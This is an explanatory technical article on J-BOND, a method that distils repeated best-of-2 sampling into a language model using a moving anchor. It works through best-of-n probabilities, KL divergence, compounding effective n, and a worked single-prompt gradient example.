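# J-BOND: Repeated Best-of-2 Distillation with a Moving Anchor

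## Best-of-n sampling and why its results are distilled

J-BOND is a method for fine-tuning language models to give answers people prefer. During training, a slowly updated copy of the model generates two answers to a prompt, a separate model scores them, and the model being trained learns to produce answers as good as the higher-scoring one in a single try. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, Google DeepMind, July 2024) proposed the underlying approach, Best-of-N Distillation. J-BOND is the practical version, which needs only a few generated answers per prompt.

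J-BOND builds on best-of-n sampling, a much simpler method that generates several answers, scores them all, and keeps the one with the highest score. Most of what J-BOND does follows from the mathematics of this method.

### Policies, rewards and distance

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, picking each token at random according to probabilities it computes. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of the whole answer, so for a fixed prompt the model defines a probability distribution over answers. In reinforcement learning, which trains systems by reward, such a distribution is called a policy. Here "policy" means the language model under training, and π(y) is the probability that it produces the answer y. The prompt is fixed throughout, so we omit it from the notation.

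Developers usually train a model first to predict the next token on a huge body of text, and then on examples of good answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. The resulting model is the reference policy, π_ref, which stays fixed from then on. The next stage starts training from a copy of π_ref, and KL divergence, defined below, measures how far the model being trained has moved from π_ref.

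That next stage needs a measure of quality. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, such as two summaries of one document, and developers train a reward model on those judgements. The reward model assigns each answer a number r(y), which is higher for answers that people would probably prefer. This score is a proxy reward, an imperfect stand-in for the true reward, which is the quality people want. True reward may not exist as a number. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, point out that nobody supervises it directly. Annotators say which of two answers is better, and such data can support only an ordering. Sriraman and Block therefore prefer to measure a policy by its win rate, the chance that one of its answers beats an answer from a comparison policy, with ties counting half.

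Experimenters who need a numerical ground truth often designate a substitute for it. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the "gold" model, to stand in for human judges, and trained smaller proxy models on its labels. Comparing the two scores let them observe overoptimization, the stage at which proxy reward keeps rising while true reward falls.

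The remaining tool is a measure of how far a policy has moved from the reference policy. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence,

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = average over answers y drawn from π of log [π(y) / π_ref(y)].

KL divergence is measured in nats when natural logarithms are used, and it is zero for two identical policies. A policy that drops the worse half of the reference policy's answers and doubles the probability of the rest has a KL divergence of log 2, about 0.69 nats. Developers try to keep the divergence low. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) explains that a small divergence implies that the reference policy's capabilities are largely preserved. But KL divergence is only a rough guide. Gao and colleagues note that changes unrelated to reward can produce a large divergence, while a tiny, targeted change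 can alter behaviour substantially.

### Five answers, two draws

Best-of-n sampling draws n answers independently from the reference policy and returns the one that the reward model scores highest. Suppose the reference policy has only five possible answers to a prompt, all equally likely, and n = 2.

| Answer | Reward score | Chance in a single draw | Chance of winning best-of-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
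| A | −3.0 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| D | 1.1 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| E | 6.0 | 0.20 | 0.36 |

Answer D shows how the last column is calculated. The winner is D or worse exactly when both draws land on A, B, C or D, which happens with probability 0.8² = 0.64. The winner is worse than D when both draws land on A, B or C, which happens with probability 0.6² = 0.36. D's chance of winning is the difference, 0.28. Beirami and colleagues prove that the same rule holds for any n and any set of answers with distinct scores, with the two single-draw probabilities raised to the power n before subtracting.

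The probability of the best answer, E, has nearly doubled, and that of the worst, A, has fallen by four fifths because A can now win only if both draws produce it. At n = 8, E wins 83% of the time and A wins fewer than three times in a million.

Best-of-n depends only on how the answers rank, so E's chance of winning would still be 0.36 if it scored 600 instead of 6.

### The best-of-N distribution

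Write p(y) for the quantile of an answer: the probability that a random answer from the reference policy scores no higher than y does. Write s(y) for the probability that a random answer scores strictly lower. The capital N stands for a number of draws that someone has fixed in advance. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2025), in the conference version of *BOND*, show that best-of-N returns y with probability

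π_BoN(y) = π_ref(y) × p(y)^(N−1) × C(y),

where C(y) = 1 + q + q² + … + q^(N−1) and q = s(y)/p(y).

The proof splits the ways y can win by the position at which y first appears. If y first appears as draw i, the i−1 earlier draws must all score strictly lower, which has probability s(y)^(i−1). Draw i must be y, with probability π_ref(y), and the N−i later draws must score no higher than y, with probability p(y)^(N−i). Summing the product of these three probabilities over all i and factoring out p(y)^(N−1) gives the formula.

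The middle factor strongly favors better answers. An answer of median quality has p(y) = 0.5, so with N = 16 this factor is 0.5¹⁵, or roughly 0.00003. The last factor, C(y), corrects for repeated answers and always lies between 1 and N. It equals 1 for the worst answer, which can win only if every draw produces it. It is close to N for a good but improbable answer, because s(y) and p(y) are then nearly equal. In the table above, E has a correction of 1 + 0.8 = 1.8, and 0.2 × 1 × 1.8 equals its selection probability of 0.36.

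The quantiles in the formula are easy to estimate by drawing answers from the reference policy and finding the fraction that score no higher than y. Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026) use this in *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment* to evaluate best-of-N on models they can reach only through a restricted interface. They don't need the model's probability for any answer, because the ratio π_BoN(y)/π_ref(y) depends only on ranks.

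### Quantiles on a line, and the KL formula

A language model can phrase a paragraph in so many ways that it hardly ever produces the same long answer twice. The correction factor is therefore very close to N for all but the very worst answers, and we can treat quantiles as a continuous scale from 0 to 1.

On that scale the reference policy is flat: by the definition of a quantile, a tenth of its answers lie in the bottom tenth, and so on upwards. The best of N draws lies at or below p only if all N draws do, which has probability p^N. Differentiating gives the density of the best-of-N quantile,

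N · p^(N−1).

The average quantile under this density is N/(N+1), which is also the win rate of best-of-N against the reference policy. The win rate also follows from symmetry. If best-of-N picks from N answers sampled from the reference policy, and its pick is compared with one more sample from that policy, each of the N+1 answers is equally likely to be the best, so best-of-N wins with probability N/(N+1).

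The KL divergence takes one more line. The density relative to the reference policy is N · p^(N−1), so the divergence is log N plus (N−1) times the average of log p. Under the best-of-N density that average is −1/N. Hence

KL(π_BoN ‖ π_ref) = log N − (N−1)/N.

This grows slowly. Gao and colleagues pushed best-of-n as far as n = 60,000 and reached only about 10 nats.

Beirami and colleagues showed that the formula is an upper bound for real, discrete answers, though papers had for years quoted it as an exact identity. In their simplest counterexample, two answers are equally likely, so the true divergence can never exceed log 2, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. In the five-answer example with n = 2, the true value is 0.180 nats and the formula gives 0.193. If no answer has a probability above δ, the gap is at most 2n(n−1)δ, so it stays small when repeats are rare. The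 formula fails badly on prompts with one obvious short reply, such as a request for the capital of France, where it was already loose at around n = 20. The continuous case is a fair description of the conversational prompts on which developers mostly train.

### Best-of-N as training with a KL penalty

The standard way to train against a reward model looks quite different from drawing many answers and picking one. It adjusts the policy to maximize

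average of r(y) under π − λ · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where λ sets how heavily the objective penalizes departure from the reference policy. This problem has a well-known exact solution, which Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, derive as one instance of a much wider family:

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/λ).

Rearranged, the objective equals a constant minus λ times the KL divergence from π to this distribution. The divergence is smallest, at zero, when π equals this distribution, so this distribution is the optimum.

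Replacing the reward model's score with the logarithm of the quantile, log p(y), and setting λ = 1/(N−1) turns the exponential into exp((N−1) · log p(y)), or p(y)^(N−1). The solution is then π_ref(y) · p(y)^(N−1) up to a constant, which is the best-of-N distribution in the continuous case. With repeated answers, the match is still exact if the reward includes an extra term, log C(y)/(N−1). Sessa and colleagues observed that this term made little difference in practice and dropped it.

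N therefore controls the strength of regularization, as λ does in ordinary training, except that increasing the number of draws weakens the penalty.

| N | Win rate against the reference policy | KL from the reference policy (nats) | Equivalent λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.19 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.800 | 0.64 | 1/3 |
| 16 | 0.941 | 1.84 | 1/15 |
| 64 | 0.985 | 3.17 | 1/63 |
| 256 | 0.996 | 4.55 | 1/255 |

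Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024) independently derived almost the same expression in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*. They looked for an objective that best-of-N optimizes and found a lower bound on it. The bound is (N−1) times the average log quantile, minus the KL divergence. As N approaches 1, the solution approaches the reference policy, and as N grows without limit, it produces only the highest-scoring answer. In both limits, it matches ordinary KL-penalized training on the raw score.

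In between, the two generally differ because a log quantile behaves differently from a raw score. It ignores the scale of the scores, so a few extremely high ones cannot dominate training. It also rises steeply at low quantiles and slowly at high ones. Moving an answer from the 1st percentile to the 2nd increases the reward by log 2, as much as moving one from the median to the very top, so training mostly pushes the model to avoid bad answers. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that both features make this reward harder to exploit than a raw score. That seems plausible when the reward model gets the scale of the scores wrong, but it can't help much with ranking errors, because a bad answer that the reward model ranks first also has the highest log quantile.

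*BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) derives the policy with the highest possible win rate at a given KL divergence from the reference policy. This optimal policy uses the quantile itself as the reward, while best-of-n uses its logarithm, but the two policies are very close. At the divergence of best-of-2, the paper's formulas give the optimal policy a win rate of 67.6%, against 66.7% for best-of-2. Someone who cares about win rate and wants to stay near the reference policy therefore has very little to gain from a target other than best-of-n.

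### Paying once instead of every time

The drawback of best-of-N is how much computation it needs each time it is used. For every answer that reaches a user, the model has to generate N candidates and the reward model has to score them all. A service that answers a million prompts with N = 16 generates sixteen million answers and discards fifteen million. Running the draws in parallel shortens the wait but saves no computation, and Amini and colleagues put the loss of throughput at a factor of N. Sriraman and Block still describe the method as widely used in 2026, and it has the advantage over training methods of leaving the model's weights unchanged.

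Distillation moves the extra computation of best-of-N from inference to training. In general, it means training a policy so that one sample from it follows the same distribution as the output of a procedure that uses more compute. Here that procedure is best-of-N, and the target distribution is π_BoN. If training succeeds, the policy needs one generation per answer and no reward model after training. Dai and Du describe this as amortization, since training builds into the weights once the search that best-of-N repeats for each prompt. The developer still has to choose N, and a large value takes a lot of compute to distil and can lead to overoptimization.

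The most obvious way to distill best-of-N is to fine-tune the model on the winning answers to many prompts. Amini and colleagues tried this on a small model that writes film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the reward model, and found that it gave a poor trade-off between reward and KL divergence. Their method instead trains the policy to minimize its KL divergence to π_BoN. It came closer to true best-of-N than any other fine-tuning method in the comparison, but best-of-N itself still did better. At about the same time, Gui and colleagues trained on the worst of the N answers as well as the best. Both methods fix N before training starts, whereas J-BOND distills best-of-2 repeatedly to reach larger values of N.

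## How repeated best-of-2 multiplies the effective n

Suppose a developer has distilled best-of-2 perfectly, so that one answer from the new policy is as good as the better of two from the reference policy. The better of two answers from the new policy is then as good as the best of four from the reference policy. If the developer distills that result and draws two again, the better one is as good as the best of eight. Each round doubles the effective n because it picks between two answers that are each already as good as the best of n reference answers.

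Repeated best-of-2 has the same structure as a knockout tournament. With four answers from the reference policy, the first round keeps the better answer in each of two pairs, and the final picks the best of the four. A first-round winner has the same distribution as a single answer from the distilled policy, so sampling two answers from that policy replaces the first round and leaves only the final. After M − 1 rounds of distillation, one more best-of-2 is equivalent to the final of a tournament with 2^M entrants.

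### The composition rule

F(r), the cumulative distribution of rewards, is the probability that an answer from some policy scores at most r on the reward model. By the same reasoning as for quantiles in the previous section, the best of n draws scores at most r with probability F(r)^n, so best-of-n turns F into F^n.

Nothing in this argument depends on which policy supplied F. If the policy's cumulative distribution is already F^n, another round of best-of-n gives

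(F^n)^n = F^(n²),

and M rounds give F^(n^M). With n = 2 the result is F^(2^M), the cumulative distribution of best-of-2^M on the reference policy.

The five equally likely answers from the previous section show this. Best-of-2 returns D or worse with probability 0.64. Two draws from the distilled policy are both D or worse with probability 0.64², or 0.41, the same as for four draws from the reference policy (0.8⁴). The probability of the best answer, E, is 0.36 after one round and 0.59 after two.

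The rule doesn't assume that answers are rare or that rewards are continuous. It also holds when scores tie, provided best-of-n picks at random among the tied winners. Selection then shifts probability from lower scores to higher ones without changing the proportions among equally scored answers.

The exponent on F is the policy's effective n, the n for which best-of-n on the reference policy would give the policy's current distribution. It need not be a whole number, because the best-of-n formula defines a valid distribution for any real n of at least 1, as Beirami and colleagues point out. For example, a policy partway through its first round might have an effective n of 1.5.

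### The iterative BOND loop

Sessa and colleagues turn the composition rule into a training procedure called iterative BOND. It keeps a second copy of the model, the anchor, whose answers supply the target.

1. Set both the policy and the anchor to the reference policy.
2. Train the policy to imitate best-of-n of the anchor, leaving the anchor unchanged.
3. Replace the anchor with the trained policy.
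4. Return to step 2.

One pass through steps 2 and 3 is a round. The developer chooses a small n, such as 2, but never has to choose the large N, because every round ends with a usable policy and training can stop after any round. J-BOND follows this template with n = 2, except that it moves the anchor a little at every training step.

The reward model stays the same, but the standard an answer has to meet keeps rising. An answer of median quality for the reference policy beats half of the first anchor's answers, a quarter of the second's, a sixteenth of the third's and one in 256 of the fourth's.

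This re-ranking makes the growth exponential. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) studied a similar loop without it in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, where image generators learn from pictures their own users have picked. A user sees K pictures and picks one with probability proportional to exp(r), where r is the picture's score, so higher-scoring pictures win more often but not always. In the limit of large K, each round multiplies a picture's probability by exp(r), up to a constant. After t rounds the factor is exp(t · r), the same factor that ordinary KL-penalized training gives with λ = 1/t. The exponent grows by the same amount each round because r never changes. In iterative BOND, the log quantile against the current anchor takes the place of r and doubles from one round to the next.

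Sessa and colleagues tested the loop on XSum, a task of writing short summaries of news articles. The policy was a T5 model (an older Google language model), and the reward model judged whether the article supported the summary. They replaced the anchor every 1,000 training steps and compared iterative runs with n = 2 and n = 4 to direct distillation of best-of-4, best-of-8 and best-of-16. The direct runs levelled off, sooner for smaller N, while both iterative runs kept improving. The n = 4 run improved faster, as expected from the rule, because one round of best-of-4 is equivalent to two rounds of best-of-2.

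The iterative and direct runs followed essentially the same curve when average log quantile was plotted against KL divergence. This is good evidence that repeated small selections lead through the same policies as one large selection. It is weaker evidence about how fast the effective n grows, because the curve would look the same if each 1,000 steps had multiplied it by 1.6 instead of 2.

### Exponential in n, linear in KL

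The table applies the previous section's formulas for continuous rewards to perfect rounds of best-of-2. The mean quantile is relative to the reference policy.

| Round | Effective n | Mean quantile, n/(n+1) | KL from the reference policy (nats) | KL added by this round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.500 | 0 | n/a |
| 1 | 2 | 0.667 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.800 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.889 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
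| 4 | 16 | 0.941 | 1.84 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 1024 | 0.999 | 5.93 | 0.69 |

Doubling n adds log 2 − 1/(2n) nats of KL divergence. The second term soon becomes negligible, so each later round adds about log 2, or 0.69 nats. KL divergence therefore grows linearly with the number of rounds, while effective n grows exponentially. Sixteen perfect rounds would pass n = 60,000, the largest value Gao and colleagues tried.

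The average score can keep rising after round 4, even though the mean quantile changes little because it cannot exceed 1. If the reference policy's scores follow a normal distribution, four rounds raise the average score by about 1.8 standard deviations and ten rounds by about 3.2.

The last column shows that a policy can stay close to its anchor in every round and still end far from the reference policy. Each round leaves the new policy 0.19 nats from that round's anchor. Ten such steps add up to only 1.9 nats, yet the final policy is 5.93 nats from the reference policy. This happens because KL divergence averages the log probability ratio over the final policy's answers. A round of best-of-2 multiplies an answer's probability by twice its quantile under that round's anchor, so the factor is close to 2 for the best answers. After ten rounds, nearly all the policy's answers rank near the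 top under the early anchors, so each early round contributes almost log 2 (0.69 nats) to the total.

The linear growth also depends on which direction the divergence is measured in. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) shows that the divergence from the reference policy to best-of-n, averaged over the reference policy's answers, is at most n − 1 − log n, and exactly that for continuous rewards. This comes to 0.31 nats after one round and about 1,016 after ten. The usual measure stays modest because it averages only over answers the new policy still gives, while the other direction also counts the ordinary answers that the new policy has almost stopped giving.

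### Why a real model departs from the rule

The composition rule is exact for probability distributions, but a training run only approximates each step, most obviously when distillation is incomplete. If each round stops early and multiplies the effective n by 1.7 instead of 2, ten rounds give about 200 instead of 1,024. This 15% shortfall per round lowers the final n by about four fifths, but lowers the KL divergence from the starting policy by only about 1.6 nats.

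Developers may accept such shortfalls deliberately. *Extreme Region Policy Distillation* (2026) used only 10 distillation steps per round in its repeated distillation experiments on the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B, compared with 16 or 32 in earlier experiments. The student did not fully match its teacher after the first round, but the paper still recommends the shorter rounds when distillation is repeated.

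Errors also carry over between rounds, because the imperfect policy becomes the next anchor. *Trust Region Policy Distillation* (2026) analyses a milder case, where each step moves the student a fraction α of the way towards one fixed teacher. Each step multiplies earlier errors by 1 − α, so they gradually fade. The remaining gap is at most ε/α, where ε is the long-run error per step.

Iterative BOND has no fixed teacher to correct its errors. If the first round reaches an effective n of 1.8 instead of 2, perfect later rounds reach 3.6, 7.2 and 14.4, each 10% below its target. When a round leaves too much probability on bad answers, selection in the next round reduces it. But best-of-2 can only choose among answers that the anchor produces, so it cannot recover a good answer that the policy no longer produces.

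A moving target can also destabilize training. *FASTER* (2026), a reinforcement learning paper, distilled the highest-valued of N candidate actions into a single policy. This policy performed substantially worse than the paper's own method, which keeps the selection step. The paper attributes this to a target that kept shifting as the value estimates changed. The concern applies only partly to iterative BOND, because its reward model never changes and its anchor is fixed within each round.

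Limited model capacity matters more as the target narrows. A language model uses one set of weights for all prompts and cannot adjust the probability of each answer separately. Suppose the best possible answer to a prompt has a probability of one in a million. Under the best-of-2 rule, that probability should roughly double every round. But an anchor that generates two answers per prompt will almost never produce this answer in the early rounds, so training cannot reinforce it directly. The model has to improve mainly by learning what good answers to many prompts have in common, and this is not guaranteed to move each prompt's distribution exactly from F to F².

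Ties and a small number of possible answers also limit progress. Suppose the reward model only marks answers right or wrong, and half the reference policy's answers are right. Three rounds raise the share of right answers to 75%, 94% and 99.6%, so further rounds can improve it very little. The composition rule still holds, but the table's KL column does not, because the divergence cannot exceed log 2. For a policy that spreads its probability evenly over L answers, Beirami and colleagues find that KL levels off around n = L. In the five-answer example, KL cannot exceed log 5, or 1.61 nats, although the table lists 5.93 at round 10.

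The divergence can also grow in bursts. Beirami and colleagues constructed a case with 200 possible answers, in which the third-best, second-best and best had probabilities of 10⁻¹, 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁵. The divergence flattened, rose again near n = 1,000, when the second-best answer began to appear, and rose once more near n = 100,000. With repeated best-of-2, those rises would come at about rounds 10 and 17.

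Some of the KL in a real run does not increase reward. Sessa and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter Gemma model with two ways of moving the anchor. Reward rose equally in both runs, but KL rose significantly more in one. Inferring effective n from KL alone would therefore overstate how much selection has taken place. The win rate against the reference policy, w, is a better guide, because n = w/(1−w) for continuous rewards. A policy that wins 80% of comparisons by the reward model's scores has an effective n of about 4, which should require a KL of 0.64 nats. If the measured KL is 2 nats, most of it has not raised the score.

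### Where the unmixed loop ends

If the rounds were perfect and continued forever, the limit would follow almost immediately from the composition rule. For any answer below the top score, F is less than 1, so F^(2^M) goes to zero as M grows. For the top-scoring answers, F equals 1, so F^(2^M) stays at 1. Yang, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Faster WIND*, prove that the loop converges to the reference policy restricted to the reward model's top answers, with the probabilities rescaled to sum to 1. Answers tied for the top keep their relative proportions. If the procedure instead breaks ties by a strict order, as Sessa and colleagues assume in their derivation, the loop converges to a single answer.

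Yang and colleagues also describe this limit as the solution of a game in which two players each choose a policy. A player's payoff is the average logarithm of the probability that its answer scores at least as high as the opponent's, minus λ times the KL divergence of its policy from the reference policy. A pair of policies is a Nash equilibrium if neither player can raise its payoff by changing only its own policy. The unmixed loop leads to an equilibrium of the game with λ = 0, where there is no KL penalty and both players use the limiting policy.

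Ferbach and colleagues reach the same limit for image generators whose users sometimes pick the worse picture, so selection doesn't have to be perfectly accurate. The average of exp(r) still rises every round by an amount at least proportional to its variance, and it stops rising only when all remaining pictures have the same reward.

For long answers, this limit is very far off. If the top answer has a probability of 10⁻³⁰ under the reference policy, it takes about 100 perfect rounds to become common. The theorem is more useful for showing that the loop never settles at a finite effective n by itself. Since the proxy reward determines which answers rank highest, increasing the effective n too far leads to overoptimization.

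### Mixing the reference policy back in

Yang and colleagues analyse a second version of the loop that pulls the policy back towards the reference policy in every round. In its simplest form with best-of-2, the new policy is

π_new ∝ (best-of-2 of π)^(1/(1+λ)) · π_ref^(λ/(1+λ)).

This is a weighted geometric average. At λ = 0 the reference policy drops out and the loop is the unmixed one. Yang and colleagues prove that for any λ above zero the mixed loop converges to an equilibrium of the game with that λ. At the equilibrium,

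π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · [probability that y scores at least as high as an answer from π]^(1/λ).

The policy π appears on both sides because it is its own opponent.

Yang and colleagues do not convert this equilibrium into an effective n, but for continuous rewards the conversion takes only a few lines. A policy with effective n equal to m is proportional to π_ref · p^(m−1), where p is the quantile under the reference policy. An answer at quantile p beats this policy with probability p^m. Substituting both expressions into the equilibrium condition gives

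p^(m−1) = p^(m/λ), so m − 1 = m/λ and m = λ/(λ−1).

This makes sense only when λ is greater than 1. For smaller values, no effective n satisfies the condition.

Following the loop round by round shows what happens instead. Best-of-2 of a policy with effective n is proportional to π_ref · p^(2n−1). Raising the factor p^(2n−1) to the power 1/(1+λ) gives the next value,

n_new = 1 + (2n − 1)/(1+λ).

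With λ = 2, the sequence runs 1, 1.33, 1.56, 1.70 and approaches λ/(λ−1) = 2. With λ = 1, it rises by one half each round without limit. With λ = 0.5, the pull towards the reference policy is weak enough that growth is still exponential, but slower. The sequence grows by a factor of about 4/3 per round and reaches 34.5 after ten rounds, compared with 1,024 without mixing.

The same λ has a much milder effect when the opponent is fixed. If that opponent is the reference policy, the previous section's relation λ = 1/(N−1) gives N = 1 + 1/λ.

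| λ | Effective n, fixed opponent: 1 + 1/λ | Effective n, moving opponent: λ/(λ−1) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.25 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 1.67 | 3 |
| 1.1 | 1.91 | 11 |
| 1 | 2 | no finite limit |
| 1/15 | 16 | no finite limit |

Against a fixed opponent, the policy's effective n rises to 1 + 1/λ and stops there. If the improved policy then becomes the opponent, the best reply to it has an effective n of 1 + 1/λ + 1/λ², and each further replacement adds the next power of 1/λ. The series converges to λ/(λ−1) when λ exceeds 1 and grows without bound otherwise. A developer who chose λ = 1/15 to get best-of-16 against a fixed opponent would therefore see the effective n grow without bound if the opponent kept being replaced.

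The set of real answers is finite, so the mixed loop has a limit even when λ is 1 or less. For those values of λ, if the reference policy gives all answers equal probability and their scores are distinct, the equilibrium condition puts all the probability on the top answer, as in the unmixed loop. Yang and colleagues ran simulations of this kind with 20 prompts, 100 equally likely answers per prompt, and random scores. Their mixed runs used values of λ from 0.01 to 0.1, well below 1, so the pull could not prevent collapse onto the top answer.

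Those simulations compared the mixed loop with an alternative called WIND (win rate dominance), in which the payoff is the win rate instead of its logarithm. Dai and Du write its equilibrium as π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(w(y)/λ), where w(y) is the win rate of y against π. The two equilibria were very close at small λ, and Yang and colleagues prove that the difference vanishes as λ approaches zero. At ordinary values of λ, the equilibria can differ greatly. A win rate lies between 0 and 1, so the KL from the reference policy cannot exceed 1/λ in WIND. The mixed loop has no such bound because the logarithm of a win rate has no lower limit.

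Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025), in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, found a similar threshold in the loop with noisy human choices. They mix by averaging, drawing a share of each round's training data from a fixed reference distribution. If that share exceeds 1 − 1/K, where K is the number of candidates per choice, the loop converges to a unique limit, and small errors in the reward shift that limit only slightly. For K = 2, this threshold is one half. In the mixed best-of-2 loop, the reference policy's weight is λ/(1+λ), which exceeds one half exactly when λ exceeds 1. They also show that without mixing the limit is unstable, because a tiny reward error can change which answer has the highest reward and so move all the probability to a different answer.

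J-BOND's extra KL penalty pulls the policy towards the anchor, which keeps moving away from the reference policy. Because J-BOND does not mix the reference policy back in, the mixed theorem does not apply, and the amount of compounding depends on how fast the anchor moves and when the developer ends the run.

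## One training step of J-BOND

Every J-BOND training step moves the policy a little towards best-of-2 of the current anchor, then moves the anchor a little towards the policy. Each step tries to reduce the Jeffreys divergence, a weighted sum of the KL divergence in its two directions:

(1 − β) · KL(target ‖ π) + β · KL(π ‖ target).

Here the target is the anchor's best-of-2 distribution, π is the policy, and β lies between 0 and 1. The first term, the forward KL, averages over answers from the target, while the second, the backward KL, averages over the policy's own answers. The J in J-BOND stands for Jeffreys.

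Sessa and colleagues give the method as pseudocode, under the name Algorithm 2. Steps 1 to 5 apply to each prompt in a batch.

1. Draw one answer from the policy and two from the anchor.
2. Score all three with the reward model.
3. Compute the forward gradient from the better anchor answer.
4. Compute the backward gradient from the policy's answer.
5. Compute the gradient of an extra KL penalty, of strength γ, that holds the policy near the anchor.
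6. Combine the gradients, average them over the batch and update the policy's weights.
7. Move the anchor's weights a fraction η of the way towards the policy's new weights.

The reference policy supplies the starting weights for both models and plays no part after that.

### One prompt with numbers

Suppose the prompt asks for an explanation of tides that a child could follow. The scores and log-probabilities below are invented.

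| Answer | Source | Reward score | Log-probability under the policy | Log-probability under the anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y | policy | 0.2 | −142.6 | −142.9 |
| a₁ | anchor | 1.4 | −137.0 | not needed |
| a₂ | anchor | 0.6 | not needed | not needed |

The log-probability of an answer is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, which is why the numbers are so large. Its gradient, ∇log π(y), is the direction of change in the model's weights that raises log π(y) fastest. A training step adds up such gradients, each with a multiplier. A positive multiplier makes the answer more likely and a negative one makes it less likely.

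With β = 0.5 and γ = 0.5, the forward part contributes (1 − β)∇log π(a₁) = 0.5∇log π(a₁), because a₁ is the better anchor answer.

The backward part concerns y, which scored below both anchor answers and therefore gets a reward of −log 16, or −2.77. The reward would have been 0 if y had matched or beaten either of them. The algorithm then subtracts the log-ratio, log π(y) − log π_anchor(y), from −2.77. The log-ratio is 0.30 here because the policy gives y a slightly higher probability than the anchor does, so the return is −3.07.

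J-BOND can then subtract a baseline, which is the average return of the other policy answers in the batch, say −0.95. This makes the gradient estimate less noisy without changing its expected value. The return is 2.12 below the baseline, and multiplying this difference by β gives −1.06. The extra penalty subtracts γ times the log-ratio, which is 0.15, so the total multiplier on ∇log π(y) is −1.21.

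If y had scored 0.9, between the two anchor answers, its return would have been −0.30, which is 0.65 above the baseline. Its multiplier would then have been 0.325 − 0.15 = 0.175. A reward of zero still makes an answer more likely, because the average answer does worse. A score of 9 would have given the same multiplier, since the backward part gives a reward of zero to every answer that isn't the worst of the three.

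In the Gemma experiments, each update averaged over 128 prompts. With η = 0.02, the new anchor's weights are 98% the old anchor's and 2% the updated policy's. η controls the speed of compounding, as described in the next section.

### The forward part copies the winner

The only term in KL(target ‖ π) that depends on the policy is the average of −log π(y) over answers sampled from the target. Reducing it is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on those answers.

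Two anchor draws are enough to do this without bias, because the better one is by definition a sample from best-of-2. The forward part needs no quantiles. It also does not depend on the winning margin, so a₁ would have had the same multiplier whether it had beaten a₂ by 0.01 or by 100. The losing answer gets no gradient of its own, though its score is still used in the backward part.

### The backward part and the −log 16 reward

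For continuous rewards, best-of-2 gives an answer 2p(y) times its probability under the anchor, where p(y) is now its quantile among the anchor's answers. Substituting this into KL(π ‖ target) and differentiating gives an update in which ∇log π(y) has the multiplier

log p(y) − [log π(y) − log π_anchor(y)],

averaged over the policy's answers. This is a policy gradient, the standard update in reinforcement learning, with the log quantile as the reward and a KL penalty towards the anchor. An implementer should note that one sentence in the paper gives the estimated quantile itself as the reward. The derivation requires its logarithm.

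p(y) is unknown, and an estimate from two anchor answers can only be 0, ½ or 1. The logarithm of 0 is minus infinity, so Sessa and colleagues replace the log quantile with the two-valued reward from the example. An answer at quantile p scores below both anchor answers with probability (1 − p)², so its expected reward is α(1 − p)², where α is the penalty.

They choose α so that this equals log p for an answer of median quality:

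α · (1 − 0.5)² = log 0.5, so α = −4 log 2 = −log 16 ≈ −2.77.

The penalty applies only if y scores strictly below both anchor answers. One formula in the paper's appendix uses "less than or equal to" instead. With a reward model that only marks answers right or wrong, this would be harmful because it would penalize a right answer whenever both anchor answers were also right.

The two curves also meet at p = 1, where both are zero, and near p = 0.11, but they differ elsewhere. The crude reward is somewhat below log p between 0.11 and 0.5, and slightly above it between 0.5 and 1. As p approaches 0, the crude reward levels off at −2.77, while log p falls without limit.

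Policy gradients depend on the reward only through its expected value, so it is possible to work out which distribution the crude reward aims at when used alone. Maximizing it with a KL penalty of weight 1 towards the anchor gives, by the formula for KL-penalized training in the first section, a density over anchor quantiles proportional to

16^(−(1−p)²).

The table compares this with the exact density, 2p. The anchor's own density is 1 throughout.

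| Quantile p under the anchor | Exact best-of-2 | Crude reward alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.12 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| 0.75 | 1.50 | 1.61 |
| 0.9 | 1.80 | 1.86 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.91 |

The crude reward gives a result surprisingly close to exact best-of-2. The mean quantile is slightly higher, at about 0.676 instead of 0.667, and the KL divergence from the anchor is 0.209 nats instead of 0.193. Best-of-n would need n ≈ 2.09 and a KL divergence of 0.216 nats to reach the same mean quantile, so the distortion does not worsen the trade-off between win rate and KL.

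The crude reward distorts the target distribution at both ends. About 1.6% of answers would come from the anchor's bottom tenth, compared with 1% under exact best-of-2. The top tenth gets 19% of the probability under either target, but the crude reward gives answers within it nearly equal weight. The density there rises only from 1.86 to 1.91, compared with 1.8 to 2 under exact best-of-2.

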